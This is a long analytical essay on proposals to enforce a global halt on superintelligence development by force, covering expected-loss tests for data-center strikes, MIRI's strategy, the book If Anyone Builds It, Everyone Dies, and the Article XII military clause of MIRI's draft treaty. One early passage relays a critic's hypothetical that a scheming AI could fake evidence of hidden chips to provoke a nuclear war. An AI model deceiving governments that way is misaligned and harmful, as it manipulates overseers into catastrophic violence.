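The test counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, which a nuclear war probably would not. Someone who gives future people great weight should mainly compare the chances of extinction on each side, and replace f with the chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known estimate of about a 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear war causes human extinction in the next hundred years. If the chance of a major nuclear war in that period is 1 in 10, the estimate implies that such a war would have about a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity. The break-even p then drops to 0.2%. Weighting future people this heavily strengthens the case for striking more than any other consideration, because it gives almost no weight to billions of deaths.

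The possibility of faulty intelligence weakens the case for a strike. If the attackers have only a 50% chance of being right about the building, the expected benefit halves while the risk of war stays the same, and the break-even p rises to 24%. The United States and its allies were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003 after years of inspections. The forum critic also suggested that a scheming AI that wanted humanity out of the way could fake evidence of hidden chips in Russia and let governments start the war.

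Destroying a data center may not prevent extinction in the long run, because its owner could rebuild it. If a single strike has only a 10% chance of preventing extinction, the break-even p is 60%. The attackers can strike again, but each strike brings a new risk of war. If that risk is 10% per strike, five strikes carry a 41% chance of at least one nuclear war. If the five together had a 50% chance of success, which the original example gave to a single strike, p would have to exceed 49%.

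A supporter of the threat can answer that the first strike might make a second unnecessary, because other governments would then believe the warning. A threat that everyone obeys causes no deaths, and the test covers only what to do after someone has defied the threat.

The test also compares a strike with doing nothing, which would rarely be the only alternative. The critic pointed out that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could spend trillions on making AI safe, and could use sanctions or cut off a defiant country's internet access and chip supply. Those measures would lower p before any strike. They would probably do more against North Korea than against China, which has its own chip industry.

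### A danger that the target does not see

In both hypotheticals, the threatened government does not share its attackers' beliefs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to keep the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were plainly improving itself at an accelerating pace.

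A government that strikes to avoid falling behind has a different motive from Yudkowsky's. It need not think extinction likely, and it may fully intend to build the same system itself. The target could not easily tell which motive was behind a strike, and would have good reason to assume the selfish one.

Scher and colleagues reply that a halt needs military force as a last resort because some governments may wrongly see a recklessly built superintelligence as beneficial. This is a fair answer to the complaint that a coalition is not entitled to act on its own estimate of p, since a government always has to act on its own beliefs. But it does not reduce q, because a country that regards its data center as a source of medicines and economic growth will see the strike as an unprovoked attack and respond accordingly.

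In the critic's most uncomfortable example, Uganda, which has no nuclear weapons and has signed no agreement, builds an AI to look for a cure for a disease that plagues the country. Foreigners order it to stop or be bombed. The critic thought this wrong even if they offered compensation. But if bombing Uganda had a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a major nuclear war, the strike would pass the test for anyone who put p above 0.12%, or about 1 in 800. The test therefore lets strong countries bomb weak ones on suspicions that would not justify bombing each other.

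### Acting on an extreme or disputed estimate

One forum user went beyond the complaint about crude utilitarian reasoning, arguing that people who know their estimate is far above that of most experts should hesitate to act on it, even if they have already adjusted it for the disagreement. Otherwise, the person who makes the largest mistake takes the most drastic action. The user conceded that this counted less against Yudkowsky because he was only advising governments, which would also hear from experts with more typical views.

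A defender of the proposal compared it with NATO's promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. NATO members accept some risk of global nuclear war, even though it would be worse than losing one small ally, because a believable promise protects all of them. The comparison shows that risking nuclear war for a principle is ordinary policy. But Russian leaders have understood for decades what an attack on a NATO member would mean, and no government has a comparable understanding about computer chips.

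Some opponents go further and say that a belief in near-certain extinction would justify any violence. Yudkowsky replies in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a claim does not become false because someone could use it to argue for violence. He adds that being certain a child has cancer does not make killing puppies a cure. In the terms of the test, if r is zero, no value of p is high enough. He is writing about individuals who attack AI companies, but r must also be above zero for a government's strike, and a strike that only drives a program underground might not meet that condition.

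Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean being willing to accept grave harms for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Someone who held LeCun's estimate and wanted to strike for the sake of future generations would face that problem. An estimate of five or ten percent would not raise it, because people insure their houses against far smaller risks. The estimates are hard to rely on because informed people disagree about them by a factor of thousands and have no agreed way to find out who is right.

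In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Vergara argues that pre-emptive war differs from preventive war in how certain the threatened wrong is, not how soon it will come. On that view, Yudkowsky, who considers the wrong more than 95% likely, could regard a strike on the North Korean data center as close to pre-emption even if the danger were years away. The same strike would be plainly preventive for an ally who puts the likelihood at 10%. In *Preventive War, What Is It Good For?*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) judges wars by their consequences and concludes that preventive war can be right in exceptional cases, though he condemns the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

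People can accept preventive war in principle and still reject the expected-loss test. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Hurka rejects the view that a war is proportionate if its total benefits exceed its total harms even slightly, as neither the most intuitive reading of just war theory nor the usual one. In the worked example, someone who wanted a strike to prevent at least five times as many deaths as it caused would need p to be at least 60%. By that standard, Yudkowsky would still strike, but most experts who are seriously worried about AI would not.

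A book chapter quoted in the Mises Review argues that preventive war is bound to be indiscriminate, because people become legitimate targets only by posing a threat, and soldiers who are neither attacking nor preparing to attack pose none. A defender of strikes could say that engineers training a superintelligence already pose a threat, whatever they believe about it. But the people who would starve in a nuclear famine pose no threat, and most of them would live in countries uninvolved in the conflict. For someone who thinks extinction likely, the best reply is that leaving the data center alone also exposes those people to extinction without their consent.

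### A rule that anyone could use

If the United States may bomb a data center because it sincerely fears extinction, China may bomb one in California for the same reason. The chapter quoted in the Mises Review repeats the philosopher Michael Walzer's warning that accepting preventive war would encourage wars that governments wrongly believe, or merely claim, are necessary for self-defense. AI suits such claims unusually well because outsiders cannot inspect a model that does not exist yet, and a state losing the AI race has an obvious reason to claim that the leader's data centers threaten humanity.

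Some theorists respond by narrowing the rule. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, Posner and Sykes (2005) modeled the decision to use force against "rogue" states and argued that letting states act before an attack may be proper under certain conditions. Game-theory simulations have also cast doubt on the assumption that a general permission for preventive war would lead to more wars than a ban. But simulations don't capture all the ways real states can lie about their reasons. Somebody also has to decide who counts as rogue, which in the critic's example would be the United States.

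Scher and colleagues think that writing down the conditions for using force would make them harder to abuse, and they want any attack to stop once the danger has passed. Requiring rivals to agree to a strike would probably prevent abuse better than any wording. If Washington and Beijing both had to approve, neither could use the rule as a pretext for attacking the other. This requirement would work against North Korea, but it would exempt the United States and China, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

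One forum user who thought Yudkowsky's proposal "pretty fine" still believed critics should press hardest on its legitimacy. People broadly agree on how a law becomes legitimate within a country, but not on how many countries must join a treaty before its members may threaten the rest. If NATO alone adopted the halt and threatened China, the user could not see how that would differ from the mafia sending threatening letters to AI developers. The user thought that adding China and threatening Russia probably wouldn't be enough either, and nobody in the discussion could say what would be.

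## The enforced halt restated: from MIRI's 2024 strategy to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky's TIME article did not answer most of the practical questions about enforcement. MIRI spent the next two and a half years developing his demand into a program. Its 2024 strategy did not include air strikes. In August 2025 one of its researchers reintroduced them as the last of several measures against a defiant state, and a month later Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked through an example in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

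### A shutdown, or the means to order one

MIRI's communications strategy, published on May 29, 2024, aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI, 2024). Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, but it also sought to reach advisers with national security experience, the general public, and technical readers who would hold its arguments to a high standard. In the meantime, MIRI had a "less dramatic request", which was for governments and AI laboratories to build an off-switch, meaning the controls on computing power and the procedures that would let them stop dangerous development if they ever decided to.

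The strategy does not mention military force, which is a little surprising because it largely defends bluntness. MIRI's communications manager, who wrote it, reported that several people had advised the organization to be more diplomatic, but MIRI thought only "the full unvarnished message" would move governments to act. Still, a publicity plan is not an obvious place to settle what to do about non-signatories. MIRI had not disowned the TIME article, and had listed it as background reading in another strategy update earlier that year.

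In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) made the off switch the center of a research agenda. The paper was written for US national security officials and AI governance researchers, and it spoke for MIRI's technical governance team rather than the whole organization. It defines an Off Switch as the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. The Halt is the moratorium that could follow, and it might last decades. Governments could build the Off Switch without agreeing to use it, or even agreeing on how dangerous AI is. It would also help them keep powerful AI away from terrorists.

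Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Under Light-Touch, companies carry on with little interference, much as they did in 2025. Under Threat of Sabotage, rival states keep AI development slow by threatening to wreck each other's projects. Barnett and Scher's ratings are their own judgment. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

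| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The low rating for war is doubtful. Barnett and Scher call the Halt "collectively enforced", but their executive summary and introduction name no military means of enforcing it. If almost every country has joined and none defies the rules, the risk of war may well be low. But to a country that refuses, a coalition prepared to destroy its data centers would look much like the Threat of Sabotage, for which they rate the risk of war high. They nearly concede the resemblance when they write that a sabotage regime stable enough to last might need so much monitoring and coordination that it would resemble a global Off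 Switch.

### Destruction as a last resort

Scher addressed holdouts in August 2025 at a seminar at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. He was presenting a treaty that he and his colleagues were still drafting, and warned that they might disagree with parts of his talk. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) considered both members that break the rules and countries that never join. The members would first use export controls to keep chips and expertise from these countries. If that failed, they could step up inspections, as the 2015 nuclear deal did in Iran, and then turn to sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes like those the UN Security Council has imposed on North Korea. "Destruction of AI infrastructure" was the last resort.

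None of these earlier steps appears in the TIME article. Scher also cited newer precedents than Osirak: Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. He said he did not know how effective the air strikes had been. He offered all his precedents, including the arms control treaties, as evidence that states have done similar things before, but told his audience not to conclude that a halt would be easy.

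He acknowledged that inspectors might not find small data centers and that he was unsure how anyone could verify a ban on AI research. Both problems also limit what force can do, since a coalition cannot bomb a site it has not found, and bombing would do little about an algorithm researchers have already worked out.

Scher also warned that if the United States and China knew inspectors would come for their chips in a year, either country might first set some aside for a secret project. The treaty would then have created hidden data centers in the countries that were supposed to lead its enforcement, where an air strike would be most dangerous.

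### A nuclear power that thinks it is all nonsense

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They wrote it for the general public and ended it with appeals to officials, politicians, journalists and voters. Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent commentator on AI, quotes its proposals at length in his *Book Review* (2025).

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AI into places where observers from several treaty powers can monitor it. They also want to ban publishing research into more powerful and efficient AI techniques. Yudkowsky gave no number for his cap on computing power in 2023, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without monitoring, because nobody can calculate where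 the danger begins. Eight H100s would need about 40 years at full speed to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they are not asking any country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind", whereas Yudkowsky had written in TIME that the policy might start with the United States alone.

To show how enforcement would work, they imagine that the United States, Britain, China and Russia all take the danger seriously. Another nuclear power thinks it is "childish nonsense" and that advanced AI will make everyone rich, so it starts building a data center to push AI further. The four powers must tell this country that the data center scares them, ask it not to build, and make clear that if it goes ahead, they will have to destroy the data center "by cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes".

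If the country threatens to answer with nuclear weapons, Yudkowsky and Soares want the allies to say that they will attack anyway, "because datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons". They also want the allies to offer the country treaty membership on equal terms, with its GPUs monitored like everyone else's. They do not want the allies to try to lower its place in the world order.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the warning "is not a threat to force compliance", because the allies would be acting out of terror for their own lives and their children's. This is hard to accept, because telling a country to stop or be bombed is a threat whatever the motive. But the motive matters to how the country responds, and it may suspect that the allies just want to stay ahead. The book's best answer to that suspicion is the offer of equal membership, because a state that wanted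 the lead would hardly let foreign inspectors monitor its own chips. The offer is only convincing if the allies have already accepted the limits themselves.

The claim about data centers and nuclear weapons compares the worst harm each could do, not how likely that harm is. The choice of allies also makes enforcement easier in the example. Russia, the target in Yudkowsky's 2023 illustration, is now one of the enforcers, which leaves France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as the powers that might defy the halt. The book's example does not cover the United States or China refusing to stop.

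### The online supplement

MIRI's long online supplement to the book answers common objections. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* mostly argues that force would not be necessary, because a government that understood the danger would have no reason to defy the ban when its own people would die too. MIRI thinks people who expect defiance are picturing leaders who believe AI has a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It argues that even those leaders would probably not defy a coalition of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain.

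MIRI concedes that some leaders may see the odds that way. This is a real possibility, since many experts see the same odds or better ones. MIRI writes that if a country still pressed ahead, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required", and that saving humanity would justify even a war if that country escalated. Like Yudkowsky in 2023, it wants the signatories to announce this in advance to avoid miscalculation.

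MIRI calls this kind of treaty and enforcement "precedented" and cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025. That strike shows that a government will sometimes bomb a facility to stop a dangerous technology. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not authorize its members to bomb one another.

The supplement also contains a sample treaty. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI says that members of the US House and Senate, among others, had asked for concrete proposals. It stresses that it is not expert in policy and may have made foolish mistakes. The treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is separate from the draft agreement MIRI published in November 2025, but both use the term Protective Actions for sabotage, seizure or military action to stop the development of superintelligence. In an annotation,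 MIRI says it does not recommend preparing to stop AI development later instead of stopping it now, because it considers the situation already out of hand, though its technical governance team works on that option for governments that prefer it.

### How the wording changed

| Text | What would trigger force | Means | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME article, March 2023 | A country outside the agreement is "building a GPU cluster" | Air strike | Accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" |
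| Yudkowsky's clarification, two days later | A non-signatory is building a data center "that might kill everyone on Earth" | Conventional strike | Strike even if the country threatens to retaliate |
| Scher's talk, August 2025 | A member or non-member carries on despite other measures | Destruction of AI infrastructure | Not mentioned |
| The book, September 2025 | A country builds a data center "to further push AI capabilities" | Cyberattack, sabotage or conventional air strike | Strike even if the country threatens to retaliate |
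| MIRI's sample treaty, 2025 | "Credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence | Cyberattack, seizure or military action | Not mentioned in the clause on force |

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rules out the "nuke data centers" misreading. Yudkowsky and Soares write "conventional" twice and make plain that any nuclear threat would come from the other side. They also add a request and an offer to the warning. These changes mainly soften the presentation, and on the central point they keep the position Yudkowsky took two days after the TIME article, that a nuclear threat should not stop the strike.

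The sample treaty's trigger for military action is broader than it looks. It seems the narrowest because it requires evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, but members must assume that any AI development beyond the treaty's limits has that aim unless the treaty's agency has authorized it. The limit for a training run is 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took. Nobody can tell in advance which data center would be fatal, and the treaty gets around this by treating every large one as if it would be. A country training an ordinary chatbot outside the treaty could therefore meet the test for military action, though the action must also be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, follow milder measures.

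### What reviewers made of it

Mowshowitz praised the book and agreed that governments should prepare for a possible treaty, but did not endorse its central demand. He was not convinced that a ban is the only way to survive. He thought people who are convinced should say so, including the part about destroying data centers. He first thought the limit of eight GPUs was insane, but decided that anyone who accepts a limit at all is only disagreeing about the number. He believed governments could monitor the hardware if they all wanted to, though he did not know what they would do about consumer GPUs in the long run.

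He expected the old jokes about nuking data centers to return, and replied that *Book Review* readers should see a treaty "enforced the way any other treaty would be enforced". Yudkowsky's defenders said the same in 2023, but in the book's example, as in the 2023 proposal, the target has never joined the treaty. Mowshowitz also thought the biggest obstacle to a deal was the United States, not China, and the book's example does not cover an American refusal to join.

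Other critics rejected the book's premise that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called the book "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress" and described its argument as a chain of thought experiments and unexamined premises. For a reader who agrees, no danger could justify the strike, even after better diplomacy. Yudkowsky and Soares had softened the approach to a defiant country, but that could reassure only readers who already took the danger seriously.

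### Calls for a ban that left force out

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement did not mention a treaty, penalties or military action. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, former US Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, former national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

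A month earlier, more than 200 public figures, including Hinton and Bengio, had called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They wanted robust enforcement but did not say how it should work, and they sought limits on particular dangers rather than a halt. People as far apart as Rice and Bannon could sign a one-sentence prohibition partly because it did not commit them to a method of enforcement. They might have found it much harder to agree on how to respond to a nuclear power that ignored it.

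## MIRI's 2025 draft agreement and its clause on military action

Article XII of the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would let any member attack AI hardware anywhere in the world, as a last resort, to prevent superintelligence. Most of the other 14 articles are meant to make such attacks unnecessary by limiting training, moving chips to places where inspectors can watch them, and giving governments a quick way to settle suspicions. MIRI presents the draft as a way to avert war, since governments that understand the danger might otherwise attack without trying anything else first.

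The same articles would also make an attack easier. Scher and colleagues note that chips gathered at declared sites are easier to monitor and, if necessary, to disable. They did not require the sites to be far from cities, partly because they expect members could shut down a data center "without much collateral damage".

The clause on force is easy to miss because it is in an appendix, while the main text mentions only "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI development". In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published a shorter version in conference proceedings, leaving out the treaty text and referring readers to the longer report.

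### The limits

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | Up to 1 week | Up to 17 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it first | 1 week to 2 years | 17 minutes to 28 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years | More than 28 hours |

The times for 16 chips come from Scher and colleagues, who assume the chips run at half their top speed in a fast, low-precision number format. The times for 10,000 chips follow from the same assumptions.

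Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The limit is twice the eight GPUs Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book. Scher and colleagues chose it so that anyone training on a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training computation.

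For a training run between the two limits, the developer would have to show its code and data to the agreement's technical staff. An American and a Chinese inspector on site would each have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques from an approved list, and the staff could pause the run if they became concerned about the model.

By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of those models are free to download, so the draft does not try to stop people from using them. It bans only further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ FLOP.

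Chip controls alone would not stop the algorithmic research that the draft also restricts. MIRI cites early findings that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. Governments would therefore also have to monitor researchers. A member of the MIRI team guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working, progress would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate. That guess assumes that humans drive AI research, but AI systems have since taken on a growing share of it.

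### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could add others. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff organization that tracks chips and sets technical standards. Scher and colleagues propose a small council because these countries lead the world in AI and because a few governments can change the rules faster than many.

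The Council could amend the agreement on its own, and other members could only make recommendations. A country that joined would thus let Washington and Beijing rewrite its obligations, including the conditions under which other members may bomb it. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could also change the training limits immediately for 30 days, so a previously legal training run might become grounds for an attack.

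Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, is hard to include in this structure because China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Deadlines for a suspicion

A member that suspects another of cheating would notify that member and the Council. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

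An accuser that was not satisfied with the explanation could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Both Council members would have to agree. The host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and meanwhile other members could watch the site and search anyone who left. The host could reject individual inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

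If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend an attack under Article XII. Scher and colleagues hope the process is fast enough that members will wait for a ruling before using force. They concede that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

Five days is very quick for diplomacy, but 10,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint. The deadlines work better for larger runs, since the same chips would take nearly four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A more serious gap is that the Council has no deadline for approving an inspection or reaching a verdict.

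### Article XII, paragraph by paragraph

The first of Article XII's nine paragraphs claims a right of self-defense under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, and adds that superintelligence is such a large and fast-moving threat that self-defense may require "pre-emptive actions". An earlier version of the article, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same wording. Whether the right of self-defense extends that far is legally disputed.

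Paragraph 2 allows a member to act when it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or "imminently intends" to. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations".

The attacker alone judges whether the evidence is credible and whether the situation is too urgent for sanctions. As in the book's sample treaty, members must assume that unauthorized AI development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. On a strict reading, those limits include the rule that inspectors must approve any run above 10²² FLOP, so a week of unapproved training on $500,000 worth of chips would count. An air strike on such a small cluster would presumably fail the proportionality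 test, but the attacker also decides whether that test is met.

Paragraph 3 gives examples of what members may do: sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and physical disablement of facilities that directly enable AI development. All of these target equipment and buildings, not researchers. But the list is open-ended and, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares's book, does not specify conventional weapons. Scher and colleagues mention "narrowly targeted airstrikes" in their commentary and clearly have nothing larger in mind, so they could easily have added the word "conventional" to the treaty text.

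Under paragraph 4, members must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That leaves much to the attacker's judgment. A strike on an electrical substation, for example, might also cut power to a town.

Paragraph 5 restricts the aims of an attack. Members may not use it as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government, extracting resources or pursuing wider military goals. They may not occupy land permanently, though temporary occupation seems to be allowed. The paragraph would be very hard to apply to Taiwan. If China struck or seized a chip factory there, it could claim to be stopping superintelligence, and it would deny that the island was foreign territory.

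Paragraph 6 requires the attacker to publish a statement when the attack begins, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the attack's purpose, identify the activities and assets under attack, and state the conditions under which the attacker promises to stop.

Under paragraph 7, the attack must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when someone verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat is over. The target can therefore end the attack by giving up its chips. This works less well if the attacker is the United States or China, because each could veto a certificate from the Technical Body and continue the attack.

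In paragraph 8, members promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. The promise binds every member, including one whose data center has been attacked. But it covers only attacks that meet the article's requirements, and a government under attack will rarely agree that the evidence was credible and the force proportionate.

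Paragraph 9 has the Council review every attack. If it finds that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can impose the same penalties as for illegal training. The article does not provide for compensating the victim.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could have left military action unmentioned, as similar agreements often do. They were explicit because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement and think it works better when everyone knows what to expect. The draft includes safeguards against abuse, but nearly all of them depend on the attacker's good faith or take effect after an attack.

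### Two cases, from suspicion to strike

Suppose a non-signatory without nuclear weapons smuggles in 10,000 H100s and houses them in a new building. A member's intelligence agency notices the cooling equipment on satellite images and shares the images with the Technical Body. The Council can ask the country for information, but the country has no duty to answer or to admit inspectors. The country also doesn't get the 36 hours and five days, because those deadlines apply only between members.

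The members already refuse to sell the country chips. They now add sanctions, freeze its assets, stop issuing visas and appeal to the Security Council. These measures might take months to work. An impatient member can point out that the site needs only 28 hours to pass the training limit, call the situation time-sensitive and escalate without waiting. The member hacks the cooling system, the country repairs it, and the member then bombs the substation and the chillers. The member publishes a statement that names the building and promises to stop once the country gives up the chips.

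The bombed country never promised not to retaliate, so it fires missiles at the attacker. The other members have agreed not to punish the attacker but are not obliged to defend it. The Council conducts its review without the bombed country.

Now suppose the suspect is a member that has hidden 1,000 H100s in a warehouse. One of its engineers flees abroad and reports the chips, relying on the draft's promise of asylum for whistleblowers, and a neighboring member complains that day. Five days later the suspect replies that the building is an ordinary data center. If the United States and China agree to an inspection at once, inspectors enter on the sixth day. A training run that began on the day of the complaint would need about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips, so it would be about half finished when the inspectors arrived.

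The Council orders the government to surrender the chips. The government refuses, sanctions do not change its decision, and the Council recommends Protective Actions. When the neighbor bombs the warehouse, the government probably would not retaliate, because it has already promised not to and two great powers have ruled against it.

The procedure works well here because both great powers cooperated and the neighbor waited for them, which Article XII did not require it to do. If India and Pakistan were both members, India could bomb a Pakistani data center on evidence it alone had judged credible, and defend the decision to the Council later. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and is unlikely to feel bound by paragraph 8 while it waits for a ruling. Requiring the Council's consent first would prevent such unilateral strikes, but it would also protect the United States and China from strikes by each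 other.

### When the suspect is the United States or China

Suppose American intelligence believes that China has hidden 100,000 chips. The United States asks for an inspection, and China refuses to consent. China can also block the Council from finding a violation, because the draft does not bar a member from voting on its own case. Scher and colleagues suggest that the Council could refer disputes to the UN Security Council, but China has a veto there too.

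Article XII would still let the United States attack without asking anyone. The United States would then be bombing a nuclear power and relying on that power's promise not to retaliate. Afterward, it could block any finding that the attack was unjustified. China would have the same options against an American site.

A defender of the draft could reply that vetoing an inspection is almost an admission of cheating. The other power would assume the worst and could restart its own training. Between these two countries, a renewed race is the more likely penalty for cheating. The threat of it may well deter both, but carrying it out would end the halt. Scher and colleagues foresee this choice, writing that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

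The suspicion would have some basis even without large-scale cheating. A member of the MIRI team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring worldwide, but says nobody knows. The top of that range exceeds the computing power of the world's largest data center in mid-2025, though the unmonitored chips would surely be scattered. He expects the unmonitored total to shrink as old chips fail, but knows of no good estimate of how long they last.

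His answer to distrust is that frightened leaders would insist on better proof. They would spend billions of dollars on verification and accept intrusive inspections, because otherwise their chips would be destroyed. He calls this "verification at gunpoint". The phrase suits a small country facing a coalition, but two nuclear powers can threaten each other, and the less worried of the two may decide that the other won't attack.

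Scher and colleagues mention some gentler tools that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could put switches in each other's declared data centers that would let either country shut down the other's chips for good. They could also build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a license, or house the most important data centers in third countries. All three would let one power stop the other's declared chips, though not hidden ones, without bombing its territory, so they look like a better way than Article XII to enforce a halt between these two countries.

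### Leaving the agreement

A member could withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, wording that Scher and colleagues take from existing arms treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable every monitored cluster and all its equipment for making advanced chips, while the other members observed. After leaving, it would still be subject to Article XII.

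These terms go further than any that Scher and colleagues found in earlier treaties. They want strict terms because one departure could set off others, and because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A small country with imported chips might comply, but to gain the right to leave, the United States would have to dismantle much of its most valuable industry under Chinese supervision, and the agreement would still permit others to bomb it.

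A government that wanted to build superintelligence would therefore have little reason to give notice. It would do better to stop cooperating without warning, while its chips were still in place and after as much of the breakout time as possible had passed.

One reader called the withdrawal terms underdeveloped and asked what superpower would give up power it could never regain. A drafter replied that the team had no particular expertise in this area and little confidence in the terms. He thought few countries would want to leave, since members could keep using AI chips and outsiders could not. Another critic said that a similar arrangement had often broken down in several war games he or she had taken part in.

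### States that never join

MIRI has answered the objection that a halt among some countries would give the lead to the rest. It grants that countries outside the agreement would cause problems even if they never came close to superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them. Companies could move forbidden research to those countries, and even a few experts moving there could make a big difference, because so few people know how to build frontier AI. Firms outside the agreement could also undercut firms inside it, and the firms inside would then lobby their governments to stay out or leave.

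MIRI's draft relies mainly on denying chips to countries outside the agreement. Members would control nearly every step in making advanced chips, and any that nonmembers already owned would wear out or become obsolete. Citizens of member states could not legally fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere, and could face arrest if they moved abroad to do it. Members would also ban imports of AI services from nonmembers.

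Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing power, and poorer countries would get help with the cost of compliance. A country that stayed out and kept pursuing superintelligence would face the same escalating measures as a member that did so, from sanctions up to the destruction of its hardware.

Most countries would probably find this persuasive. Very few could make their own AI chips, and they would give up little by accepting supervised ones if they never expected to lead in AI. The plan is weakest in its historical comparisons. MIRI names North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world handles countries that pursue a forbidden technology, but North Korea succeeded in building nuclear weapons. MIRI also hopes for at least as much participation as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has. Four countries outside that treaty now have nuclear weapons, and MIRI considers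 even one superintelligence too many.

One commenter asked how the agreement would stop a group without a state, such as a Latin American drug cartel with money, smuggling experience and an interest in new weapons. A member of the MIRI team called this a "non-trivial problem". He expected governments to treat it like the spread of other dangerous weapons, by cracking down on chip smuggling and discouraging experts from defecting. Article XII applies to groups as well as states, but a cartel's computers would still be in some country, and the draft does not require an attacker to get that country's permission.

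### A wartime alliance

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), published within days of the draft, argues that arms control treaties are an incomplete model for the agreement. It compares the agreement instead to a defensive military coalition, which rivals form to defeat an urgent threat. The essay's examples include Athens and Sparta against Persia, the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan.

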